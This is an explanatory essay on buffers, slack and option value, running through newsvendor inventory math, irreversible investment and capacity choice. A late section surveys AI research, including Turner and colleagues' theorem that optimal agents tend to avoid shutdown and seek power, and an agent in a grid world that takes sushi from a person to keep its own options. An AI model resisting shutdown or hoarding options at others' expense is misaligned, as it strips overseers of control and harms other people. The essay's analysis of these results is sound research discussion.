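# Whether a better-informed optimizer would keep buffers for their option value

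## The dispute, and how much stock a profit-maximizing shop should hold

A buffer is stock, capacity, time or money that someone holds beyond what they expect to need. Shops keep more on the shelf than they expect to sell, airlines leave spare minutes between flights, and hospitals pay for beds that stand empty most nights. Buffers cost money all the time but help only occasionally, so people trying to make a system cheaper or faster tend to cut them early. Critics conclude that optimization leaves systems cheap to run in ordinary times but fragile when something unusual happens. One reply is that people cut buffers out of ignorance, and that someone who understood how uncertain the world is would see what the buffers were worth and pay to keep them.

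An optimizer in this dispute is any person, firm or program that picks the option scoring best on a stated objective, given its model of the world. The objective is the quantity it tries to maximize or minimize, such as a year's profit or the cost of a delivery. The world model is its account of what can happen, how likely each outcome is and what follows from each choice. A fault in either one can lead an optimizer to remove a buffer. A factory manager may not know that the river floods, or may know but have a bonus that depends only on this quarter's costs.

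### The charge

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi made a clear version of the charge in *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, written in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. Vardi borrowed definitions from William Galston, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal. Efficiency comes from "optimal adaptation to an existing environment", and resilience is the capacity to adapt when that environment changes disruptively. Vardi first criticized computer science. Students learn to analyze an algorithm by counting the time and storage it uses, and the count leaves out what happens when the inputs or the machines go wrong. Vardi granted that engineers have built fault tolerance into databases and distributed systems for decades, but complained that the habit had not reached the design of algorithms.

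A year later, Vardi (2021) extended the criticism to the whole economy in *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*. Vardi argues that pursuing efficiency removes hurdles to the speed and reach of transactions, and that those hurdles also act as buffers against shocks. One example is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing fitted more efficient engines to an old aircraft design, which made the plane less stable, and relied on flight-control software to compensate. The software used data from a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software wrongly registered a stall and put the plane into a dive. Two planes crashed, and hundreds were grounded for nearly two years.

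Vardi argues that the 737 Max's engineers optimized too hard for fuel economy and time to market, at the expense of safety. That is a fair description, but people on the other side of the dispute could accept it too. An engineer who minimized total cost, including the cost of crashes, and who modeled sensor failure would very probably have paid for a second sensor. The 737 Max is therefore good evidence that a narrow objective is dangerous, but weak evidence that optimization itself removes buffers.

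The same essay also uses the example of car insurance. Vardi argues that people have to be forced to buy it because buying it is not efficient. Taken together, the insured pay in more than they get back, and the difference is the insurers' profit. In return, the buyers get resilience. Whether this counts against optimization depends on what the driver is trying to optimize. The policy is a bad buy for a risk-neutral driver, who cares only about the average outcome. A risk-averse driver, who will give up some average income to avoid a ruinous loss, may find it an excellent buy. Legally required cover is also usually for harm to other people, which a driver's private objective may leave out altogether. Vardi concludes that resilience needs action by society and that markets will not supply it unaided, but this claim is at least as much about objectives as about knowledge.

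The management writer Roger Martin makes a similar charge about American hospitals. According to Next Big Idea Club's account of his book *When More Is Not Better*, the hospitals coped badly with the pandemic because they were efficient, keeping surplus doctors, nurses and protective equipment to a minimum. Martin's counterexample is the retailer Costco, which deliberately puts more staff on the shop floor than it strictly needs.

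In the essay *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, on the blog Made of Bugs, software engineer Nelson Elhage argues that the act of optimizing for efficiency often reduces resilience. For example, an engineer who wants no waste will run a server's processor at close to 100% of its capacity, which leaves no room for a burst of traffic or a new feature that needs slightly more computation per request. Elhage adds that the tradeoff tends to get worse the further one optimizes, as improvements that don't reduce resilience, such as fixing a stupid bug, run out.

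The essay discusses rigidity as well as spare capacity. Heavily optimized code is often fast because its writers built specific facts about the problem into it, which makes the code hard to change later. Elhage had worked on Sorbet, a program for checking code, whose designers decided at the outset that it would make only one pass and draw its inferences locally. That made it fast, but it also made some features of rival systems practically impossible to add. Elhage still thinks the decision was right. But the example counts against the idea that information alone will cure fragility. An optimizer that knows more about the present has more facts to exploit, and Sorbet's designers made the program more rigid by exploiting what they knew about the problem.

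On slack, though, Elhage comes close to the other side, calling idle time and resources inefficient "in the short term, on a simplistic analysis". This suggests that a less simplistic analysis would put a value on them.

### The reply

A shop that believes it will sell exactly 100 newspapers orders 100, and runs out half the time because its belief ignores how much demand varies. If the same shop knew how much demand varies, it would order more than 100 if running out is expensive. The extra copies would raise its expected profit, so it would not need a separate preference for resilience to order them. On this view, a buffer is one more thing worth buying at the right price. Some buffers are worth even more because they have option value, the extra expected value of being able to choose later, after learning more.

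A recent argument from the airline industry overlaps with this. Yasin Alan, Vishal Ahuja and Mazhar Arıkan, who teach at three American business schools, published *Resolve the Conflict Between Efficiency and Resilience* in MIT Sloan Management Review in May 2026. They draw on their own earlier studies of millions of flights and passenger journeys, and hold that resilience does not have to come at the cost of efficiency. According to the press release, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Airlines Opt for Efficiencies That Make the System Fragile* (2026), many of the trade-offs that managers perceive result from the way airlines design and run their operations. The three professors recommend measuring what customers care about, using data to put buffers where they do most good, and working out what disruptions really cost before offering customers risky options. (A very tight connection would be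 an obvious case of a risky option.)

Only the advice about placing buffers is mainly about the world model, while the other two recommendations repair the objective. Arıkan's research on Southwest Airlines shows why an airline might need those repairs. *The Role of Route-Level Decisions in the Efficiency and Resilience* of airline operations uses the airline's passenger records and the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a rule that had restricted nonstop flights between Dallas Love Field and most major destinations. A new nonstop flight helps the people who take it. But as Arıkan explains in the University of Kansas' *Airlines can improve travel efficiency and resilience by incorporating passenger-level data*, it can also lead the airline to fly less often to the airports where those people used to change planes, which hurts other passengers. A manager who judges the decision by one route alone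 will miss that loss, however good the forecasts are.

The airline work supports the general reply to some extent, for disruptions that happen all the time. Delayed flights and missed connections are so common that an airline can estimate their frequency and cost from its own records, and then compare an extra minute on one route with an extra minute on another. Airlines have no such record for pandemics, and many of the failures that Vardi and Martin have in mind also lack one.

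### Two ways of being better informed

"Better-informed" can mean two things, and they can push the size of a buffer in opposite directions.

A better-informed optimizer may have sharper forecasts. Suppose the newsagent learns that a big football match is on tomorrow and can now predict sales to within ten copies instead of twenty. There is then less uncertainty to guard against. Or the optimizer may have a more accurate estimate of how uncertain its forecasts are. Suppose the newsagent goes back over last year's sales and finds that confident predictions were often wrong by forty copies. Tomorrow's sales are no easier to predict, but the newsagent now knows how bad the predictions are and has a reason to order more.

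The reply rests on the optimizer having a more accurate account of risk. Much of what companies buy as better information, such as more data and faster updates, is meant to sharpen forecasts, and there is no general reason to expect sharper forecasts to add buffers. A more accurate account of risk can also reduce buffers if the optimizer had been too pessimistic, but the critics are complaining about optimizers that were too confident.

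### What has to be true for the reply to work

Even an optimizer that accounts honestly for its own uncertainty will keep a buffer against a given danger only under three conditions.

The world model must assign the contingency roughly the right probability. An optimizer weighs each outcome by its likelihood in the model, so an outcome that nobody thought of gets a weight of zero, and more calculation won't change that.

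The objective must count the full loss from a shortage, which is hard even for a shop. Apostolos Burnetas, a mathematician at the University of Athens, points out in the lecture notes *Single Period Procurement Under Uncertainty* that a customer who finds the shelf empty may not come back, so a shortage costs more than the profit on one missed sale. A hospital may have no market price from which to estimate the loss. Many losses also fall on people whose interests the optimizer isn't trying to serve.

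A profit-maximizing shop will hold a buffer only if it is also the cheapest protection. A shop that can get more stock by courier within the hour does not need a full storeroom. Firms can also buy insurance, sign contracts with a second supplier, or design a product so that several different parts will fit it. An optimizer that compares all of these options may hold very little spare stock and still be well protected, though a critic who counts only the stock will call it fragile.

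### The newsvendor rule

One small model makes these conditions exact. A newspaper seller must decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and customers who find none left go elsewhere. Economists and operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its modern treatment goes back to Arrow, Harris and Marschak's *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951). They note that the idea of an inventory extends to reserves of manpower and stand-by devices, so their mathematics covers much of what people now call slack.

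Write X for the day's demand, which is uncertain, and Q for the quantity the shop orders. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. Let u be the cost of being one unit short, and o the cost of one unit left over. If demand falls below the order, the shop pays o for each of the Q − X leftovers. If demand exceeds the order, it pays u for each of the X − Q customers it has to turn away. A risk-neutral shop wants the average of this cost to be as low as possible:

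expected cost = o × E[max(0, Q − X)] + u × E[max(0, X − Q)]

where E stands for the average over all the levels that demand might take.

Now let the shop consider ordering one more unit. With probability F(Q), demand will not reach that unit and the shop will lose o on it. With probability 1 − F(Q), a customer will want it and the shop will save u. The change in expected cost is therefore

o × F(Q) − u × (1 − F(Q)).

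For small orders this is negative, and the shop should keep adding units. As Q grows, F(Q) grows with it, and the change rises through zero and becomes positive. Since it never turns back down, the point where it equals zero is the one best order. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

F(Q) = u / (u + o).

The fraction on the right, called the critical ratio, is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit left over. The shop should order up to the level of demand whose cumulative probability equals this ratio. Arrow and colleagues also allow for bulk discounts and a fixed penalty for running out. When both are zero, their condition reduces to this one.

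In an example from Seoul National University course slides, a shop buys a wetsuit for $110, sells it for $190 in season, and clears leftovers at $90. Each missed sale costs the shop $80 and each leftover costs it $20, so the critical ratio is 80/(80 + 20), or 0.8. The shop should therefore order enough to meet all demand in four seasons out of five.

When demand can take only certain values, there may be no order that covers demand with probability exactly equal to the critical ratio. Burnetas gives the general rule, which is to order the smallest quantity whose cumulative probability is at least the critical ratio. If demand is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the ratio is 0.75, the shop orders 3, because an order of 2 covers demand with probability 0.6 and an order of 3 with probability 0.8.

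### What better forecasts do to the buffer

Suppose that demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of days fall between 80 and 120. Suppose also that a shortage costs 19 times as much as a leftover, which gives a critical ratio of 0.95. The best order is then the one that covers demand on 95% of days. On a bell curve, that is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, or 100 + 1.645 × 20, which is about 133. The shop holds 33 units more than average demand, even though it is not averse to risk and cares only about average cost. To that extent, the reply is plainly right that a pure profit-maximizer keeps a buffer.

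If better forecasts halve the standard deviation to 10, the order falls to about 116 and the buffer also halves. The orders for several critical ratios are as follows.

| Critical ratio | Cost of a shortage | Order, standard deviation 20 | Order, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 times a leftover | 133 | 116 |
| 0.80 | 4 times a leftover | 117 | 108 |
| 0.50 | equal to a leftover | 100 | 100 |
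| 0.25 | a third of a leftover | 87 | 93 |

If the improved forecasts are as good as the shop believes, it can halve its buffer and still meet all demand on 95% of days, as before, though someone who saw the storeroom before and after might well suspect recklessness. The danger is that the shop overestimates how good its forecasts are. A shop that believes its standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20 orders 116 and sells out on about 21% of days, not the 5% it expected. Counting a leftover as 1, its average cost is about 63 a day, against 41 for a shop that knows how poor its forecasts are. Correcting that overconfidence would raise the order from 116 back to 133, even with no improvement in the forecasts.

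Buffers can also shrink when pooling gives the same protection with less stock. Course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology use the example of blood banks. A shortage may lead to deaths, but blood does not keep, so overstocking wastes a great deal of it, and demand at any one hospital swings widely. A common solution is for each hospital to hold a few days' supply and for the city to run a larger shared store. With the numbers above, four hospitals that each face a standard deviation of 20 and a ratio of 0.95 would hold 33 spare units apiece, about 132 in all. If their demands vary independently, their combined demand has a standard deviation of only 40, because a busy day at one hospital often falls on a quiet day at another. A fully shared store could then give the city as a whole the same 95% cover with 66 spare units, half as many. That cover would not hold in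 a disaster that fills all four hospitals on the same day, because their demands would no longer be independent.

The bottom row of the table is the most difficult case for the reply. When a leftover costs more than a shortage, the critical ratio is below one half, and the shop should order less than it expects to sell. At a ratio of 0.25, it orders 87 units against an expected demand of 100 and deliberately runs short on three days in four. The online guide *Newsvendor Problem* gives the typical case as a low-margin product that is hard to clear. If a shop selling such a product discovers that demand is more variable than it thought, it should cut its order, while sharper forecasts would lead it to hold more. (The dividing line is exactly one half only if demand is symmetric around its mean, as in a bell curve.) So a full understanding of uncertainty gives an optimizer a reason to keep spare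 stock only if a shortage also costs more than a surplus.

Someone has to estimate that comparison, and it is often the least reliable number in the calculation. Arrow and colleagues take the penalty for running out as given, and admit that outside a purely commercial firm it can be estimated only broadly. They add that earlier writers avoided the question by fixing an acceptable probability of running out in advance, and that any such choice rests on an implicit judgment of the damage. The rule can be used to work out that judgment. A planner who insists on meeting demand 99.5% of the time is acting as if a shortage cost 199 times as much as a leftover.

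### An event the shop knows about and ignores

The critics worry mostly about rare shocks, and a bell curve assigns those almost no probability. Suppose the shop learns that demand follows the same bell curve as before, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, on 99 days in 100. On the remaining day, which nobody can predict, an emergency sends demand to 300. The shop knows the emergency's probability and size exactly, and the critical ratio is still 0.95.

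For any order below 300, the probability of meeting all demand is now 0.99 times the bell-curve probability. To meet all demand with probability 0.95, the shop needs a bell-curve probability of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which corresponds to an order 1.746 standard deviations above the mean. The best order is about 135, two units more than it was before the shop had perfect knowledge of a threefold surge in demand.

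If the emergency requires 3,000 units instead of 300, the order stays at 135, because the size of the surge does not appear in the equation. The 200th unit, for example, sells only if the emergency comes, and the chance of that is 1% whether the emergency requires 300 units or 3,000. If a leftover unit costs 1 and a shortage of one unit costs 19, holding the 200th unit saves the shop 19 one time in a hundred and costs it 1 the other 99 times, for an average loss of 0.80. The same is true of the 201st unit and the 2,000th.

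The shop ignores the emergency because preparing for it would cost more than it saves. Adding an emergency of 3,000 units to the model raises average cost from about 41 a day to about 585, and nearly all of that is the expected loss from the day of the emergency. But stocking 3,000 units every day would cost about 2,870 a day, almost five times as much. The emergency also raises expected demand to 129 units a day, so the shop's buffer above expected demand falls from 33 units to 6, even though the risk of a large shortage is much greater.

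Stocking the 200th unit is profitable if 1% of the cost of a shortage exceeds 99% of the cost of a leftover, so a shortage must cost more than 99 times as much as a leftover. Below that threshold, the order rises slowly as shortages become more expensive. When a shortage costs 49 times as much as a leftover (a critical ratio of 0.98), the shop orders about 146 units. Just past 99 times, the order jumps to whatever the emergency requires, whether 300 units or 3,000, so the shop never holds an intermediate emergency reserve.

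A factor of 99 is impossible for a newsagent but may be possible for other buffers, depending largely on whether the stock keeps. A perishable item that costs $100 loses all its value if nobody needs it, so a shortage would have to cost more than $9,900. If the item lasts for many years, and storage and interest come to $10 a year, a 1% annual chance of an emergency justifies holding it if a shortage costs more than $990. Protective masks are cheap to store, and a missing mask in an epidemic can mean a sick nurse and infected patients. A hospital might easily clear the threshold if it counted all of this, but would fall far short if it counted only its own purchasing budget. So Martin's understocked hospitals could have had an excellent model of pandemics and still have bought very few masks.

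The calculation assumes that each extra unit of shortage costs the same as the last, which is often untrue in real disasters. Running out may cause a separate loss, such as bankruptcy, in addition to the missed sales. Arrow and colleagues include a fixed penalty of this sort, incurred as soon as demand exceeds stock, and quote Richard III's offer of a kingdom for a horse to show how large it can be. In the example, a fixed penalty a little over 10,000 times the cost of a leftover would justify stocking for the emergency of 300 units. The emergency of 3,000 units would require a penalty of about 225,000 times that cost, because preventing bankruptcy takes more stock while the loss from bankruptcy stays the same. A risk-averse owner would be more willing to prepare than a risk-neutral one. An owner who can walk away from a bankrupt company and leave the creditors with the rest of the loss would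 be less willing.

None of this makes the shop less fragile when the crowd of 3,000 arrives. About 2,865 people go home with nothing, and they would reasonably assume that nobody had expected them. A shop that had no idea such a crowd could come would have ordered 133.

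## An irreversible investment, and when flexibility has value

The newsvendor orders once, in the morning, and can't change the order when the customers arrive. Many decisions about buffers are less final. A company that waits a year before building a factory will know more about its market, and can then build that factory, a different one or none. If it builds now, it gives up that choice. Economists have worked out what the choice is worth, and their answer supports the claim that an optimizer that understood uncertainty would give something up to stay flexible. But staying flexible can also mean building less spare capacity.

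### The value of deciding later

Kenneth Arrow, who had co-written the 1951 paper on inventories, published the basic model with Anthony Fisher in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives its simplest form. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is irreversible, but land left wild in the first period can still be developed in the second. The planner does not know at first what developed or wild land will be worth in the second period, but will find out before making the second decision.

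Let D be the second-period benefit of developed land, and W the second-period benefit of wild land. If the planner develops now, the second-period benefit is D, whatever the news. If the planner leaves the land wild, waits for the news and then picks the better use, the benefit is the larger of D and W. Averaged over everything that might happen, which E again denotes, this benefit is E[max(D, W)].

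A less careful planner might also leave the land wild today, but choose its later use in advance by comparing averages. That brings max(E[D], E[W]), the larger of the two average benefits. Fisher remarks that this may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it, Fisher included. Option value is the difference between the two results:

option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

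Suppose developed land will certainly be worth $6 million, while wild land is equally likely to be worth $10 million or nothing, depending on whether a rare plant that grows there proves useful. Wild land is worth $5 million on average, so a planner who compares averages will choose to develop. A planner who waits for the news will keep the land wild if the plant is useful and develop it otherwise, for an average of $8 million. The option value is the $2 million difference between this and the $6 million from planning to develop regardless. Developing now is right only if it brings in at least $2 million more during the first period than leaving the land wild.

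Option value can never be negative. Whatever the news, the larger of D and W is at least as large as each of them, so its average is at least E[D] and at least E[W]. That average is therefore at least the larger of E[D] and E[W], which is the quantity the formula subtracts. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) Option value is zero when one use of the land is best whatever the news, because the news would then never change the planner's decision.

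Even a risk-neutral optimizer will give up some benefit to keep a choice open if it expects to learn something that could change its decision. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) contrasts this with an older idea of option value, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 and which later research traced to risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher called their version "quasi-option value" to distinguish the two.

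Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the calculation to a partly invented example, a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco in Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to produce corn that would grow back every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the site had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, while developing it had a 90% chance. The average future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. Even so, the option value was $328 million. The planner should leave the site alone unless developing it would bring in over $328 million more in the first period than preserving it. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop for any first-period gain.

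These examples assume that the news arrives whether or not the planner develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call a very important assumption. It is reasonable for a wild plant, since botanists can study it without anyone building on its habitat. It would be wrong for a new ferry route if the company had to run the ferry to find out how many people want to travel, and so would learn nothing by waiting.

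### The widget factory

The best-known business example comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10%, so $1 paid next year is worth $1/1.1 today, or about $0.91. A payment of $1 every year forever, starting next year, is worth $1/0.1 today, or $10.

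If the firm builds now, it pays $1,600 and sells this year's widget for $200. The average price from next year on is also $200, and $200 a year forever is worth $2,000 today. Building now is therefore worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600. Business schools usually teach firms to invest whenever this figure, the net present value, is positive.

The firm could instead wait a year. If the price rises to $300, a factory will be worth 300 + 3,000 = $3,300, which leaves a profit of $1,700 after paying for it. If the price falls to $100, a factory will be worth only $1,100, so the firm won't build and will lose nothing. The average profit is half of $1,700, or $850, which is worth $773 in today's money after dividing by 1.1. The firm does $173 better by waiting, even though it gives up a year of sales.

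That $173 is the gain from learning the price minus the cost of delay. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) also values a plan to build next year whatever the price, at $545. This is $55 less than the value of building now, because the firm loses $200 of sales and saves only $145 by paying for the factory a year later. Learning the price before deciding adds $227, because the firm avoids spending $1,600 on a factory worth $1,100, a $500 loss it would otherwise take half the time.

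Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the environmental economists' version were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why they can differ. The environmental version is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, which is $227 in this example. Dixit and Pindyck's version is what the firm gains by waiting instead of investing now, which is $173.

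The table adds one case in which the firm gets a perfect forecast today and another in which it can sell the factory back next year for what it paid.

| What the firm can do | Average value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | $600 |
| Decide now to build next year, whatever the price | $545 |
| Wait, see the price, then decide | $773 |
| Learn next year's price today, then decide | $800 |
| Build now, and sell back for $1,600 if the price falls | $827 |

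The value of waiting disappears if the firm will learn nothing by waiting, since it would then be choosing between $600 now and $545 later. It also disappears if the firm can't change its decision next year. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a rival about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. The firm then can't use next year's news, because the opportunity will be gone by the time it arrives.

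If the firm already knows next year's price, it has no reason to wait. If the price will be $300, it builds at once and makes $1,600, whereas waiting would bring only $1,545. If the price will be $100, it never builds. Before it hears the forecast, its expected gain is $800, the average of $1,600 and zero. The forecast is valuable, but it removes the reason to stay flexible. A right to sell the factory back also removes the reason to wait, while leaving the firm flexible, because it can build at once and still sell if the price falls.

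Option value is therefore lower when an optimizer already knows more, and higher when it expects to learn more later. Graham-Tomasi argues that the prospect of better research into the value of tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people believe.

The uncertainty also has to be large enough to affect the decision. Building next year is worthwhile at any price above about $145. If the firm thinks the price will move to $220 or $180, it would build in either case, so waiting teaches it nothing useful. If the possible prices are $350 and $50, the average is still $200 and building now is still worth $600, but waiting is worth $1,023. A firm that believes the narrow range when the wide one is true will build too early, and half the time it will regret owning the factory. As with the overconfident newsvendor,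 a more accurate estimate of the risk would correct the mistake.

But even a firm with the right account should sometimes build at once. Pindyck uses a version of the example with every sum halved, and finds that the firm should invest immediately if the factory costs less than $642. With the larger numbers, the threshold is about $1,283. Below the threshold, the sales the firm would lose by waiting are worth more than the chance to avoid a bad investment.

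### When the buffer is the irreversible investment

In the factory example, the flexible choice is to leave the site empty and keep the money. This is a problem for the reply, because many of the buffers that critics want, such as a spare hospital ward or power station, are expensive, specialized and hard to resell, much like the widget factory.

Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986; published in the American Economic Review in 1988) works out how much capacity a firm should install when demand varies randomly and the firm can't get its money back. Pindyck shows that uncertainty should lead the firm to build less. Uncertainty makes an extra unit of capacity more valuable, because the firm can run it when demand is high and leave it idle when demand is low. But uncertainty also makes it more valuable to wait and see whether the unit will be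 needed, and this second effect is larger.

In one of Pindyck's numerical examples, a firm that knows demand will not change should install 1.5 units of capacity. If demand instead varies with a standard deviation of 20% a year, spare units become more useful. A firm that counted this but ignored the value of waiting would install about 2.3 units, like the prudent buffer-holder in the reply. A firm that counts both should install only 0.67, less than half of what it would build with no uncertainty.

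Pindyck describes the smaller plant as a buffer against unexpected falls in demand, which is fair from the owner's point of view. But the firm's customers may be more worried about a shortage, and a smaller plant leaves them more exposed to one.

The evidence suggests that firms take the value of waiting into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines. The theory explained the size and timing of the mines' investments, and the simple net present value rule did not fit the data.

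Pindyck's result assumes that the firm can install new capacity instantly, and this assumption matters a great deal for emergencies. If demand surges, Pindyck's firm adds units the same day and misses no sales. A hospital can't add a ward on the first day of an epidemic, and if it tries to buy equipment then, it will be bidding against every other hospital. Higher costs later can reverse the decision to wait in the widget factory example. If the factory will cost more than $1,980 next year instead of $1,600, waiting is worth less than $600 and the firm should build now.

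Dixit and Pindyck's *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (1997) later extended the theory to firms with limited opportunities to expand or contract. A firm has less reason to wait if it will find it hard to expand later, or if it can easily sell what it doesn't need. So the case for a spare ward depends heavily on how long the next one would take to build. It also depends on whether the objective counts the harm to people who go without.

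### Agents whose goals nobody knows

Researchers who study artificial agents have also asked whether an agent would keep its options open whatever its goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem that suggests it often would. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and the agent's actions move it from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

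Suppose that an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall where the agent can choose between two rooms. Once it enters a room, it must stay there forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the final room matters. The three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best room is on the right. An observer who doesn't know the reward function, and thinks each order equally likely, should expect a two-in-three chance that the agent goes right.

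The general proof swaps rewards between states. It applies when the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, meaning that exchanging the labels of some pairs of states would turn the left-hand set into part of the right-hand set. If a reward function makes going left the only best choice, exchanging the rewards of those same states makes going right the only best choice. Each reward function that favors left therefore has a partner that favors right, so at most half of the rearrangements can favor left. With the two doors, two arrangements favor left, their two partners favor right, and the remaining two also favor right.

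Turner and colleagues also use averages over reward functions to define an agent's power in a state s:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 1/2 in the single room on the left, which is the average of one random draw, and 2/3 in the hall on the right, which is the average of the larger of two.

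The theorem implies that for most reward functions, an agent's best long-run policy avoids shutdown, because shutdown usually leaves it with only one possible future while staying on leaves it with many. This is worrying if people may want to turn the agent off. Similarly, in Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to die straight away, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

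The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is another case of E[max] being larger than max E, but here only the observer is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher's planner doesn't know what the land will be worth, and keeps it wild to decide after finding out. The agent at the two doors has a fixed reward function and a perfect map. It goes left at once if its best room is there, losing nothing it values, and otherwise goes right to its best room and gives up the one next door. It doesn't sacrifice anything for flexibility in either case, so the theorem gives little support to the idea that a better-informed optimizer would hold buffers.

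*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that the theorem also gives no guarantee about any particular agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats every rearrangement of the rewards alike, although designers try to choose good reward functions. Their proof also covers only optimal policies, and real systems rarely learn optimal policies in complicated environments.

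Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states at all. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but never leave, and where all it does is count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states was a poor guide to what an agent would do. Buffers raise the same problem, because a company with empty shelves may be able to rearrange them in many ways and still have nothing to sell in an emergency.

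In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices would be rational for an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all those it could have. Neither act has an advantage in a single choice between two, but in a series of choices, acts that allow more choices later do have one. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes and random desires, today's prize is the favorite only one time in ten, so the agent will probably wait.

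Gallow warns that this is different from a bias towards safety. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Its desires are random, so they include no special wish to stay alive. Other things being equal, an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because only one plan begins with safety and all the others begin with roulette. Someone who keeps a buffer usually wants guaranteed survival, but this agent favors the possibility of many later choices.

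### Paying an agent to keep future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, took a more direct approach and rewarded the agent for keeping options open. They wanted to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. They reasoned that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the robot to put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for being able to carry out other tasks after the current one.

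Each possible future task is to reach a particular state of the world. If the agent could reach that state in N steps, the task contributes γ^N, and if the agent could never reach the state, the task contributes nothing. With γ at 0.99, a task ten steps away contributes about 0.90. When the current task ends, the extra reward is the average of these contributions over all possible tasks, multiplied by a weight β that the designer chooses. Breaking the vase reduces the extra reward because it makes every task that needs the vase impossible.

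The researchers tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the agent had to move a box out of its way and could push it into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. A third had two coins to collect and two boxes. In a fourth, a dish of sushi moved on a conveyor belt toward a person who would eat it, and the researchers counted how often the agent interfered. They compared the new reward with a plain task reward and with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

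| Extra reward | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with no extra reward broke the vase every time. Turner and colleagues had suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, since that reduces the available options. The two findings are compatible because most possible reward functions distinguish between a whole vase and a broken one, whereas the task reward in the experiment didn't. The agent had already learned the best possible policy for its reward, so saving the vase would have required a different objective rather than a better world model.

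The bonus for being able to return to the start kept the agent from breaking the vase but failed with the boxes. Moving a box or collecting a coin made it impossible to restore the starting state, so the agent lost the whole bonus whatever it did and had no further reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to making an omelette, where such a bonus would treat breaking an egg and setting fire to the kitchen as equally bad. The future-task reward handled these cases because it counts how many possibilities remain. With a neural-network approximation, which the researchers tried as a step towards larger problems, the agent was less reliable and still broke the vase in about 12% of runs.

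The future-task reward caused a new problem with the sushi. The agent took the sushi off the belt because it could no longer do any task involving the sushi once the person had eaten it. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. An agent can therefore protect its own options by taking away somebody else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, on a larger scale, far-sighted agents could similarly accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else in their environment.

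Krakovna and colleagues fixed the sushi problem by comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A task that would have become impossible anyway no longer counts, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi. But the same comparison removes any reward for preparing for outside events. If a flood is going to destroy the vase, the agent gets no extra reward for carrying it upstairs.

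## A planted forest with firebreaks where the model expects fire

A timber grower has good reason to prepare for outside events such as fire, which burns the trees the grower hopes to sell. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998), Carlson and Doyle modeled a forester who prepares as well as possible, and found that the resulting forest is still fragile.

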